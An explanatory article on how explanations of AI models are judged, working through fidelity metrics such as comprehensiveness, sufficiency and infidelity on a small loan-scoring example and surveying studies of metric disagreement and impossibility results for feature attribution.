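# Criteria for judging explanations of AI systems: fidelity, comprehensibility, certainty and translucence

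## What is being explained, and where the criteria came from

An explanation of an AI system is information for a person about why a model produced a particular output or how the model behaves in general. A bank may owe one to a customer it has turned down, and a doctor may want one before acting on a computer's diagnosis. Researchers judge these explanations by criteria that include fidelity (whether the explanation accurately describes the model), comprehensibility (whether people understand it), certainty (whether it conveys the model's confidence) and translucence (whether it discloses its own limits). These names are not standardised, and researchers often use one word for several properties or several words for the same property.

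The model is a function that takes an input, such as the entries in a loan application, and returns an output, such as an estimated probability of default. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, produces this function by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit past cases. A neural network, which passes the input through layers of simple connected units, may have a great many parameters, and reading them does not tell a person why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

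### A loan model to work with

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a credit decision small enough to work through on paper. In a slightly adapted version, the model takes four entries from an applicant's credit file:

- a short credit history;
- high utilisation, meaning that the applicant already uses most of the credit available;
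- a past delinquency, meaning a seriously late payment;
- recent inquiries, meaning that other lenders have lately checked the file.

The output is a score in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Scores count from an approved reference applicant, who has none of the four entries and scores 0. With each entry equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, the model is:

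score = 4 × (short history × high utilisation) + 3 × delinquency + 2.5 × inquiries

The applicant in the example has all four entries. The score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and the lender refuses the loan. (Effects this large are unrealistic, but they keep the arithmetic easy.)

The first term adds 4 points only when a short history and high utilisation are both present. Removing either one, or both, from this applicant's file therefore lowers the score by 4 points, to 5.5. Removing an entry here means replacing it with the reference applicant's value, which is why the comparison case is called the reference input.

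### Forms of explanation

Explanations come in several forms, and a criterion that suits one form may fit another badly.

| Form | What it contains | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | A simpler model, such as a rule list, that imitates the original | "If the file shows a delinquency and recent inquiries, refuse; otherwise approve." |
| Feature attribution | A number for each feature's contribution to the output | Short history 2, high utilisation 2, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5 |
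| Rationale | The subset of features that mattered, without numbers | Delinquency and inquiries |
| Example or counterfactual | A similar past case, or an altered version of this case with a different outcome | "With low utilisation the score would have been 5.5", which means approval if the lender's cut-off lies between 5.5 and 9.5 |
| Written reasons | Ordinary sentences | "We refused the loan because of a past late payment and several recent inquiries." |

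The attribution in the table comes from baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. This method starts with the reference applicant's entries and replaces them with the refused applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, then averages what each entry adds. A short history adds 0 when it comes before high utilisation and 4 when it comes after. Both happen equally often, so the average is 2. Delinquency adds 3 in every order. The four contributions sum to 9.5, the full difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants.

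Researchers often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the largest numbers. Keeping the two largest here gives delinquency and inquiries. But as Shanklin and colleagues point out, correcting either of the two omitted entries would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would. Other researchers prefer counterfactuals. Their reason, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues report, is that a case with a different outcome gives people something to act on.

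Since amendments in 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States has required creditors that refuse credit to state their principal reasons in writing, which is in effect a rationale in sentences. The official interpretation of the rule says these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", though the creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

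All the explanations in the table's last column except the surrogate are local, meaning that each concerns one output. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, as the loan formula does. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) shows both kinds for a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, an adult man in first class, the model gave a 32% chance of survival. Being male lowered his chances, travelling first class raised them, and being an adult made little difference. Robnik-Šikonja averaged such local results over the training data to get a global explanation, in which sex was the strongest influence. Positive and negative contributions are averaged separately so that they don't cancel out.

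That passenger survived, so the model's prediction was wrong, but an explanation of the prediction can still describe the model correctly. Robnik-Šikonja treats the correctness of the prediction and the correctness of the explanation as independent, but notes that in experiments more accurate models also tended to allow better explanations.

### Why explanations need criteria

A lender can check a model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, but has no comparable way to check explanations, because loan records don't include the correct ones. Christoph Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that real data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can supply something like it.

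Robnik-Šikonja gives a simulated example. The class depends on whether an odd or even number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", and a fourth feature is irrelevant. A perfect model assigns a given input to its class with probability 1. That probability drops to 0.5 if any one of the first three features is hidden, but stays at 1 if the fourth is hidden. A method that gives the first three features 0.5 each and the fourth 0 has therefore identified the features the researcher made relevant. But real models are rarely perfect, and a model trained on such data may have learned something other than the researcher's rule.

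People can know a model completely and still disagree about how to explain its output. The whole loan formula is known, for example, but one can still argue over whether high utilisation contributed 2 points or 4. Researchers therefore judge explanations by criteria, which are qualities that an explanation ought to have.

A metric is one way of measuring a criterion. For the criterion of fidelity, one metric is the share of applicants for whom a surrogate and the model reach the same decision. Another is how far the score falls when the features in a rationale are replaced with reference values. Two metrics for the same criterion can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a poor result may come from a flaw in the explanation or from a metric that does not suit it.

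### The 1995 taxonomy

Many of today's criteria come from research on neural networks in the 1990s. Networks could classify well, but what they had learned was spread across many connections, so researchers tried to recover it as rules of the form "if A and not B, then class 1". Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the effort to Gallant, who at the end of the 1980s used networks inside expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) and wrote a routine to extract rules from a simple network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on such methods, many of them from the 1990s. Interest then fell, but it has recovered in recent years because researchers again want to interpret neural networks.

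The methods worked in very different ways. SUBSET went through the network unit by unit and looked for every combination of incoming connections strong enough to switch the unit on. Duch notes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that the number of combinations doubles with each connection, so four connections have 16 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Craven (1996) developed TREPAN in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. It treated the trained network as an oracle: it gave it inputs, collected its outputs and grew a decision tree that produced similar ones. Craven names predictive accuracy and comprehensibility as two of the criteria most often applied to any learned model. The trees also had to be judged on their fidelity to the network, because they were meant to represent it.

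In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) argued that people might never realise the full potential of neural networks without some form of explanation. They proposed a taxonomy for comparing rule-extraction techniques, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues set out its five dimensions.

Expressive power is the logical language of the rules. A Boolean rule is either true or false, while a fuzzy rule can be true to a degree between 0 and 1 (Holena, 2005, *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*). Translucency is how far a method looks inside the network, and Andrews and colleagues sorted methods into three classes on that basis. Portability is whether a method works on ordinary networks or needs a special design or training procedure. Algorithmic complexity is the computing effort a method requires. Zhou reports that rule extraction is NP-hard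 in many cases, so the time needed can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem.

The last dimension is the quality of the rules, and it has four parts. In Zhou's notation, f_N(x) is the network's answer for a case x, f_R(x) is the answer the rules give, and h(x) is the true answer. Over a set of test cases:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Suppose a set of loan rules extracted from a neural network gives the same answer as the network for 95 of 100 past borrowers, and correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid in 80 of the 100 cases. Its fidelity, or agreement with the network, is 95%, and its accuracy is 80%. Zhou shows that these two criteria can conflict. Rules meet the third criterion, consistency, if retraining the network and extracting rules again leads to the same classifications of the test cases. Researchers measured the fourth,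 comprehensibility, by counting the rules and the conditions in each. According to Zhou, these four criteria were still the prevailing framework in the field in 2004.

### The 2018 list

By then a different family of methods, based on perturbation, was taking shape. These methods change the input, measure how the output changes, and attribute the change to the features they altered. They need no access to the model's internals, so they work with any kind of model, and they usually produce a set of feature contributions for a single case instead of a list of rules for all cases. *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) is the source of a longer list of properties for judging explanations of this general kind. Molnar's textbook presents the list in two parts.

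| Property | What it covers | In the 1995 taxonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| **Of the method** | | |
| Expressive power | The form of the explanations: rules, trees, weighted sums, sentences | Yes |
| Translucency | How far the method looks inside the model | Yes |
| Portability | The range of models the method can handle | Yes |
| Algorithmic complexity | The computing effort | Yes |
| **Of a single explanation** | | |
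| Accuracy | How well the explanation predicts unseen cases | Yes |
| Fidelity | How closely it matches the model's predictions | Yes |
| Consistency | How similar explanations are between different models with similar predictions | Yes, in another sense |
| Comprehensibility | How well people understand it | Yes |
| Stability | How little it changes between similar inputs to the same model | No |
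| Certainty | Whether it reflects the model's confidence; also how uncertain the explanation itself is | No |
| Degree of importance | Whether it shows which of its parts mattered most | No |
| Novelty | Whether it shows that a case lies far from the training data | No |
| Representativeness | How many cases it covers, from one to all | No |

The division is useful because a lender can determine the first four properties before seeing any applicant's file, whereas the others depend on what the method returns for a given case. The division is not entirely clean, because judging stability or consistency requires comparing at least two explanations.

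Some of the older criteria also changed when they were applied to other kinds of models. In 1995, two rule sets were consistent if they refused the same applicants, even if one relied on delinquency and the other on inquiries. Molnar's version requires the explanations themselves to be similar, so the same pair would fail. Molnar finds this property tricky because two models can reach similar predictions from different features, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Accuracy has also become harder to apply, because a rule list can predict whether the next applicant will default, but the four feature contributions that explain one refused application aren't meant to predict other cases.

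Degree of importance, one of the added properties, is missing from the loan rationale "delinquency and inquiries", which doesn't indicate which of the two weighed more. Novelty, another addition, would matter for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, for whom both the score and its explanation may be worthless. Molnar warns that it is unclear how to measure several of these properties correctly.

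### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) found little agreement on what interpretable machine learning is or how to measure it. It proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely the test resembles actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task with real users. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives an example in which doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and the researcher compares their results with a reasonable baseline. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a demanding baseline is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task. For the loan model, the test might be whether credit officers who see the explanations catch more errors in applicants' files. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence,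 but it is also the most expensive because it takes up experts' time.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the output would change if the input changed. Counterfactual simulation would expose a weakness in the B-Shap attribution. Someone who reads that high utilisation contributed 2 points will probably expect a score of 7.5 without it, but the model gives 5.5. A forced choice might miss this problem because the four numbers look sensible.

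Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, with shallower trees counting as easier to understand. It takes few resources, and it suits methods still in development and cases where experiments on people would raise ethical problems. Molnar adds the condition that someone should already have tested that type of model on people. For decision trees, Robnik-Šikonja cites a user study by Piltaver and colleagues, which found that comprehensibility depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf people had to reach to answer a question about the tree. Without such a study, a proxy for comprehensibility is only a guess about what people find easy. Fidelity depends less on human studies, because a researcher can compare a surrogate's answers with the model's directly.

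## Fidelity: whether the explanation matches the model

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents the model, so even a wrong prediction, like the one for the Titanic passenger, can have a faithful explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, distinguish understanding how a model behaves on given data from understanding the unknown process that generated the data. A faithful explanation shows an auditor what the lender's model penalises, but it shows an economist why people default only if the model is right about the world.

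A surrogate's fidelity limits how far its accuracy can differ from the model's. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 95 of 100 borrowers, and the model predicts repayment correctly for 90 of them, the surrogate must be correct for at least 85 and at most 95. As Molnar notes in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, an explanation with high fidelity to an accurate model is therefore also accurate. Low accuracy is acceptable when the model itself is inaccurate and the aim is only to explain the model.

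### Same decisions, different reasons

A surrogate's fidelity is usually measured by how often it agrees with the model, as in Zhou's formula. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, that a faithful explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. A surrogate can agree with the model very often and still represent that process badly.

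Suppose the lender refuses every applicant whose score is above 6. The model then refuses people who have a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two entries. The table compares the model's decisions on 100 past applicants with those of two surrogates. The delinquency rule, the earlier example of a surrogate, refuses anyone with both a delinquency and recent inquiries. The history rule refuses anyone with both a short history and high utilisation.

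| Entries in the file | Applicants | Score | Model | Delinquency rule | History rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 90 | 0 to 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| All four | 7 | 9.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Short history, high utilisation, delinquency | 1 | 7 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 1 | 5.5 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Short history, high utilisation | 1 | 4 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

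The delinquency rule has a fidelity of 98% and the history rule 99%, but they share no features. An applicant with all four entries who trusted the delinquency rule would expect approval after clearing the delinquency. The model would score that applicant 6.5 and reject the application again. Lower utilisation would reduce the score to 5.5 and get the loan approved, but the delinquency rule doesn't include utilisation.

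The rule scores so well because the four entries mostly occur together in these files or not at all. Across all 16 possible combinations of entries, counted equally, the delinquency rule agrees with the model on only 11, and the history rule on 15. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases it was measured on. It also needs a baseline, since a rule that approves everyone would agree with the model on 92 of the 100 applicants.

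Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found a similar problem in an experiment with LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for similar inputs. Their model was a small decision tree that identified which of 12 copyists had written a page of a twelfth-century Bible. They could read the tree's rules and check LIME's reasons against them. With the original features, LIME gave top ranks to the features the tree used and correctly showed which ones counted for or against the prediction. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, LIME got some of the reasons wrong, but its measure of fit to the tree's outputs (R², where 1 is a perfect fit) rose from 0.13 to 0.39.

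Some researchers test fidelity to the process directly by intervening inside the network. They propose that a small set of internal components, called a circuit, performs a task, then disable the other components and check whether the network can still do it. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three published circuits and identifies six ways in which such experiments often differ. The scores were highly sensitive to these details. One is the value that replaces a disabled component's signal, such as zero or the signal's average, which depends on the texts used to compute it. Researchers who look inside the model therefore still have to choose a comparison, as they do with metrics that use only inputs and outputs.

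### Removing what the explanation names

An attribution or a rationale makes no predictions of its own, so a researcher cannot simply count agreements. Most metrics instead test it by removing features and watching the score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two such metrics for rationales. ERASER is a collection of seven language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation seems to people, and a model may have relied on other words entirely. For fidelity, DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare the model's output before and after deleting words. If s is the model's score, x the full input and R the rationale:

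comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency loss = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the score falls sharply when the features in the rationale are removed. A low sufficiency loss means that those features alone nearly reproduce the score. DeYoung and colleagues call this loss "sufficiency", although lower values are better. They use the probability of the predicted class as the score, but the calculation works equally well with the loan model's log-odds.

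For the refused applicant, the rationale "delinquency and inquiries" has a comprehensiveness of 5.5, because removing those two entries takes away 5.5 points. Its sufficiency loss is 4.0, because keeping only those two entries leaves out the 4 points from short history and high utilisation. The table compares this rationale with other two-entry rationales.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
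|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4.0 |
| High utilisation, delinquency | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7.0 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |
| High utilisation, inquiries | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7.0 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4.0 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |

(Swapping high utilisation for short history in the second and third rows changes nothing.) "High utilisation and delinquency" ranks first on comprehensiveness and "delinquency and inquiries" ranks first on sufficiency, so which rationale a researcher calls more faithful depends on the metric.

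The reversal comes from the interaction between short history and high utilisation. Removing either one removes all 4 of their joint points, so naming just one of them raises a rationale's comprehensiveness. Keeping only one also loses all 4 points, so naming just one worsens the rationale's sufficiency. If every entry added a fixed number of points regardless of the others, a rationale's comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss would always sum to 9.5, and the two metrics would always rank rationales in the same order.

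DeYoung and colleagues' own results contain a disagreement of this kind. To score attributions, they took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and averaged the results. On e-SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, they tested attention weights, the numbers a network uses internally to weigh words. These weights did slightly better than random numbers on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency loss (0.583 against 0.487). LIME beat random numbers on both (0.437 and 0.389). DeYoung and colleagues did not claim their metrics were the best available, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

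### Checking the numbers in an attribution

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an attribution only to pick out its top features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. Their metric treats an attribution as a forecast of how far the score will drop when the input changes:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

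Here φ is the attribution and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. For the loan applicant, I is 1 for each removed entry and 0 for the others, so φ · I adds up the contributions of the removed entries. The formula then subtracts the actual drop from this sum and squares the difference, so a lower score means a more faithful attribution.

The B-Shap attribution gives short history 2, high utilisation 2, delinquency 3 and inquiries 2.5. A second attribution gives each entry the drop caused by removing it alone, which is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 respectively. If the researcher removes one entry at a time, the second attribution has no error, while B-Shap is off by 2 points for two of the four entries and has an infidelity of 2. If the researcher removes all four at once, the drop is 9.5. B-Shap predicts this exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while the second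 attribution predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this dependence is general. Removing features one at a time makes the single-removal attribution optimal. Very small changes to single features favour the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Removing random groups of features, with a particular weighting, makes Shapley values optimal. If the only change is to replace the whole input with the reference input, every attribution that adds up to the full difference in output is optimal. Many existing explanation methods are therefore optimal for some version of the infidelity test, and the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

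Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) relax the test. Their faithfulness correlation, as Shanklin and colleagues set it out, requires the attributions only to rise and fall with the drops in score, not to equal them. The researcher draws random sets S containing a fixed number of features and computes:

faithfulness correlation = Corr(sum of φ over S, s(x) − s(x without S))

For the loan applicant, the correlation depends heavily on the fixed number of entries in each set. Over all sets of one entry, the B-Shap attribution has a correlation of −0.75, which suggests it is badly misleading. The correlation rises to 0.45 for sets of two entries and 0.95 for sets of three. B-Shap understates the effect of removing either short history or high utilisation alone, but this error matters less as the sets grow.

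Deletion and insertion curves, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), test only how an attribution ranks the features. For deletion, the researcher removes features from the most to the least important and records the model's score at each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a reference input, such as a blurred image, and restores the features in the same order. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

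| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries, short history, high utilisation | 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 0, 3, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 4.7 |
| High utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, short history | 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 3, 5.5, 9.5 | 3.6 |

The average score is used here instead of the area. The top row, which follows the B-Shap attribution, does better on insertion, while the bottom row does better on deletion. The interaction again causes this difference, because removing high utilisation first changes the score by 4 points, but restoring it first has no effect.

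### One requirement with parts left open

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can affect several metrics at once. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features, and three attributions for it. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. The result doesn't depend on erratic model behavior, because switching on a feature never lowers this model's score.

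To show where the metrics part ways, they write them all in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of explanation e = A over ω [ℓ(ω; s)]

In this formula, each ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, which the researcher must specify. The assessment rule ℓ determines which model responses to that comparison count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation A combines the assessments into one number, usually their mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They sort the metrics into three families, shown here with the metrics described above. They also show that deletion, which is not one of the eight, fits the same form.

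| Family | Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence: the numbers should match or track changes in the score | Infidelity | Inputs changed by I | Squared error, with a minus sign | Mean |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without a random set of fixed size | Forecast drop paired with actual drop | Correlation |
| Dependence: disturbing the named features should move the score | Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Drop in score | Only one comparison |
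| | Deletion | Inputs without the top-ranked features | Score, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Retained support: the named features should support a high score | Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Drop in score, with a minus sign | Only one comparison |
| | Insertion | Inputs with the top-ranked features restored | Score | Mean |

The third family also includes metrics that disturb the unnamed features and reward an explanation if the score stays put.

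The metrics may differ because they measure the same quantity with some error. Researchers might also hold rival concepts of fidelity. For example, one might require the model's internal computation to use the named features, while another requires only that removing them lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that fidelity is a single requirement that is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that the explanation must make a true claim about the model, but the requirement doesn't specify what that claim is.

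For example, the rationale "delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the score depends on these entries, or that these entries are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so each metric can be correct about the claim it tests. The rationale might also be meant to explain the refusal instead of the score. In that case, with a cut-off of 6, the two rationales compared above tie, because removing either one leads to approval and neither is enough for a refusal by itself.

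The loan example also suggests that measurement error does not fully explain why rankings conflict, since they do so here even though the formula is known and every figure is exact. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about their eight metrics, which differ in the quantities they define as well as in how well they estimate them.

Their case against rival concepts is weaker. The framework includes only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, which excludes tests of internal circuits and methods that retrain the model. Shanklin and colleagues find that the metrics share a standard of evidence, but they had chosen metrics that do. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, where it is convincing. But the two loan surrogates show that even when agreement is nearly perfect, there can still be a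 dispute over whether an explanation should match the model's outputs or its process.

If the diagnosis is right, researchers should state what an explanation claims and choose comparisons that test that claim, based on the explanation's intended use, instead of looking for the one correct metric. For a credit refusal notice, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the refused applicant with one who only just qualified for approval.

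### Tests of the metrics themselves

Fidelity metrics also disagree in experiments on real models. They measure different things, and measurement error can increase the disagreement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used psychologists' methods for checking the reliability of tests. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, and it reached 86% accuracy. They used four explanation methods to produce saliency maps, which are attributions with a number for each pixel. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which produces similar-looking maps without using the network.

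They scored the maps for 10,000 test images with three metrics. One removed the most relevant pixels first, another removed the least relevant first, and the third correlated each pixel's attribution with the effect of removing it alone. They removed a pixel by replacing its colour with either the dataset's average colour or a random one.

The researchers first tested whether a metric ranked the explanation methods in the same order from image to image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37. Low agreement between images doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, since one method might truly explain images of frogs better and another images of trucks.

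That reason doesn't account for disagreement between metrics that score the same maps of the same images. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and most-relevant-first removal ranged from 0.34 for one explanation method to 0.00 for another. For most-relevant-first removal, scores with average replacement colours and scores with random ones had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77, and the choice of colour changed which explanation method came first.

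The oddest result came from removing the least relevant pixels first, where the score should fall slowly if the map is good. The edge detector was among the best performers, although its maps contain no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is because edge detectors give low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. A metric can therefore rate a map highly because of a feature of photographs unrelated to fidelity. The study covers one network and one task, and the researchers present it as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not as a measure of how often they are.

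Later studies found disagreement on other kinds of data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics for local explanations of models that classify tabular data, such as the data in a loan file. The metrics disagreed, so users had no clear way to pick the most faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) studied networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as linked atoms. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Azzolin's team describes the metrics as versions of one formula with different settings and recommends choosing the settings to suit the task. The team also questions whether fidelity is always a sensible goal when designing such networks.

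Tests of faithfulness also disagree about explanations written in ordinary sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-or-fail tests to explanations that four language models wrote for the ECQA question set. On average, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from two fair coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for Llama-70B.

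Another line of work tries to find out which metrics deserve trust. Chan and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

diagnosticity = P(the metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can look up which of two real explanations is more faithful, so researchers used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. According to the summary in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness distinguished the two kinds better than the other metrics did. This test can weed out bad metrics, but a metric can pass it just by separating real explanations from random ones. Neither of the competing loan rationales is random, and the two metrics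 that did best give conflicting results for them.

### Inputs the model has never seen

All the removal tests share a technical problem because they run the model on inputs unlike those in its training data. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and replacing pixels leaves speckled photographs. In a credit file, a researcher might set the number of accounts to zero while the average balance per account stays at $5,000. The model still produces a score for that impossible file, although its training data included no files like it. If the score drops, the removed feature may have been important, or the file's strangeness may have caused the drop.

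Some of DeYoung and colleagues' figures are hard to interpret for this reason. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average sufficiency loss for LIME was −0.154, meaning that the model was on average more confident when given only the selected words than when given the whole passage. The metric cannot show whether the missing words were distracting or the model is overconfident about fragments.

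Some replacements make the problem worse than others, but Tomsett and colleagues note that there is no way to know in advance which one will keep an image within the range the network has learned. Removal can also destroy too little information. Yeh and colleagues point out that when scattered pixels are deleted, the neighbouring pixels still show most of what was there, so they propose removing whole squares instead.

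Another remedy is to train a new model on the altered data, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues (2019) do this in a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove from the training images the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most relevant, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. But ROAR requires a lot of computing, and it evaluates an explanation method as a whole, so it cannot show whether one applicant's explanation is faithful. It also tests a different model from the one that made the original decision, and the new model may learn to use information that the old one did not.

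A designer can avoid removal tests by building the explanation into the model. DeYoung and colleagues describe models in which one part selects a passage and another makes the prediction from that passage alone. They therefore regard the passage as faithful by construction, though the reasons for selecting it remain unexplained. Cynthia Rudin goes further by arguing for simple models, which need no separate explanation because people can read them.

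### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

An explanation can score perfectly on one fidelity metric and still leave a basic question about the model unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to an input's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over the reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate effects of single features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP (a widely used family of Shapley methods) and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

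People often use such attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A refused applicant may want to know whether lower utilisation would help. Suppose now that utilisation is a percentage, with the applicant at 80% and the reference applicant at 20%, and consider two models that use no other feature:

- In the steady model, the score rises evenly from 0 at 20% utilisation to 2 at 80%, and keeps rising.
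- In the peaked model, the score rises from 0 at 20% to 3 at 60%, then falls evenly to 2 at 80%, and keeps falling.

Completeness requires the attribution for utilisation to be 2 for both models, because the scores at 80% and 20% differ by 2. But reducing utilisation to 75% improves the applicant's score under the steady model and worsens it under the peaked one, and the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which model the lender uses.

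Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist under mild conditions. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its behaviour further away until the attribution reaches the desired value. This requires a model family flexible enough to allow such changes, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and some reference inputs that lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.

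The theorem puts this in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly switches to the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For any test based only on a complete and linear attribution:

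specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to testing whether the model responds to a feature at all. An attribution of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, although Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference about eligibility criteria.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To look beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a very simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, picked 20 cases and varied features by up to 10% of their range in each direction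 to find the true effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both the direction of an effect and the features that mattered. Simpler methods, including the gradient and LIME, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images they were no better than guessing.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model. If the user knows that the score is a plain weighted sum, an attribution reveals the effect of each feature. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, whatever the model. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which changes matter, running the model on many inputs altered in those ways, and looking at the results. The applicant at 80% utilisation could learn more from the score at 75% than from any complete attribution.

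The result also shows that an attribution's fidelity depends on what it is taken to describe. Both utilisation models receive an attribution of 2, which is exactly right for the difference from the reference applicant. Yeh and colleagues' metric would give it a perfect infidelity of 0 if the only change tested were the jump from 80% to 20%. But an applicant who reads the 2 as advice about the next five percentage points may end up with a worse score.

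## Plausible explanations, and reasons written by language models

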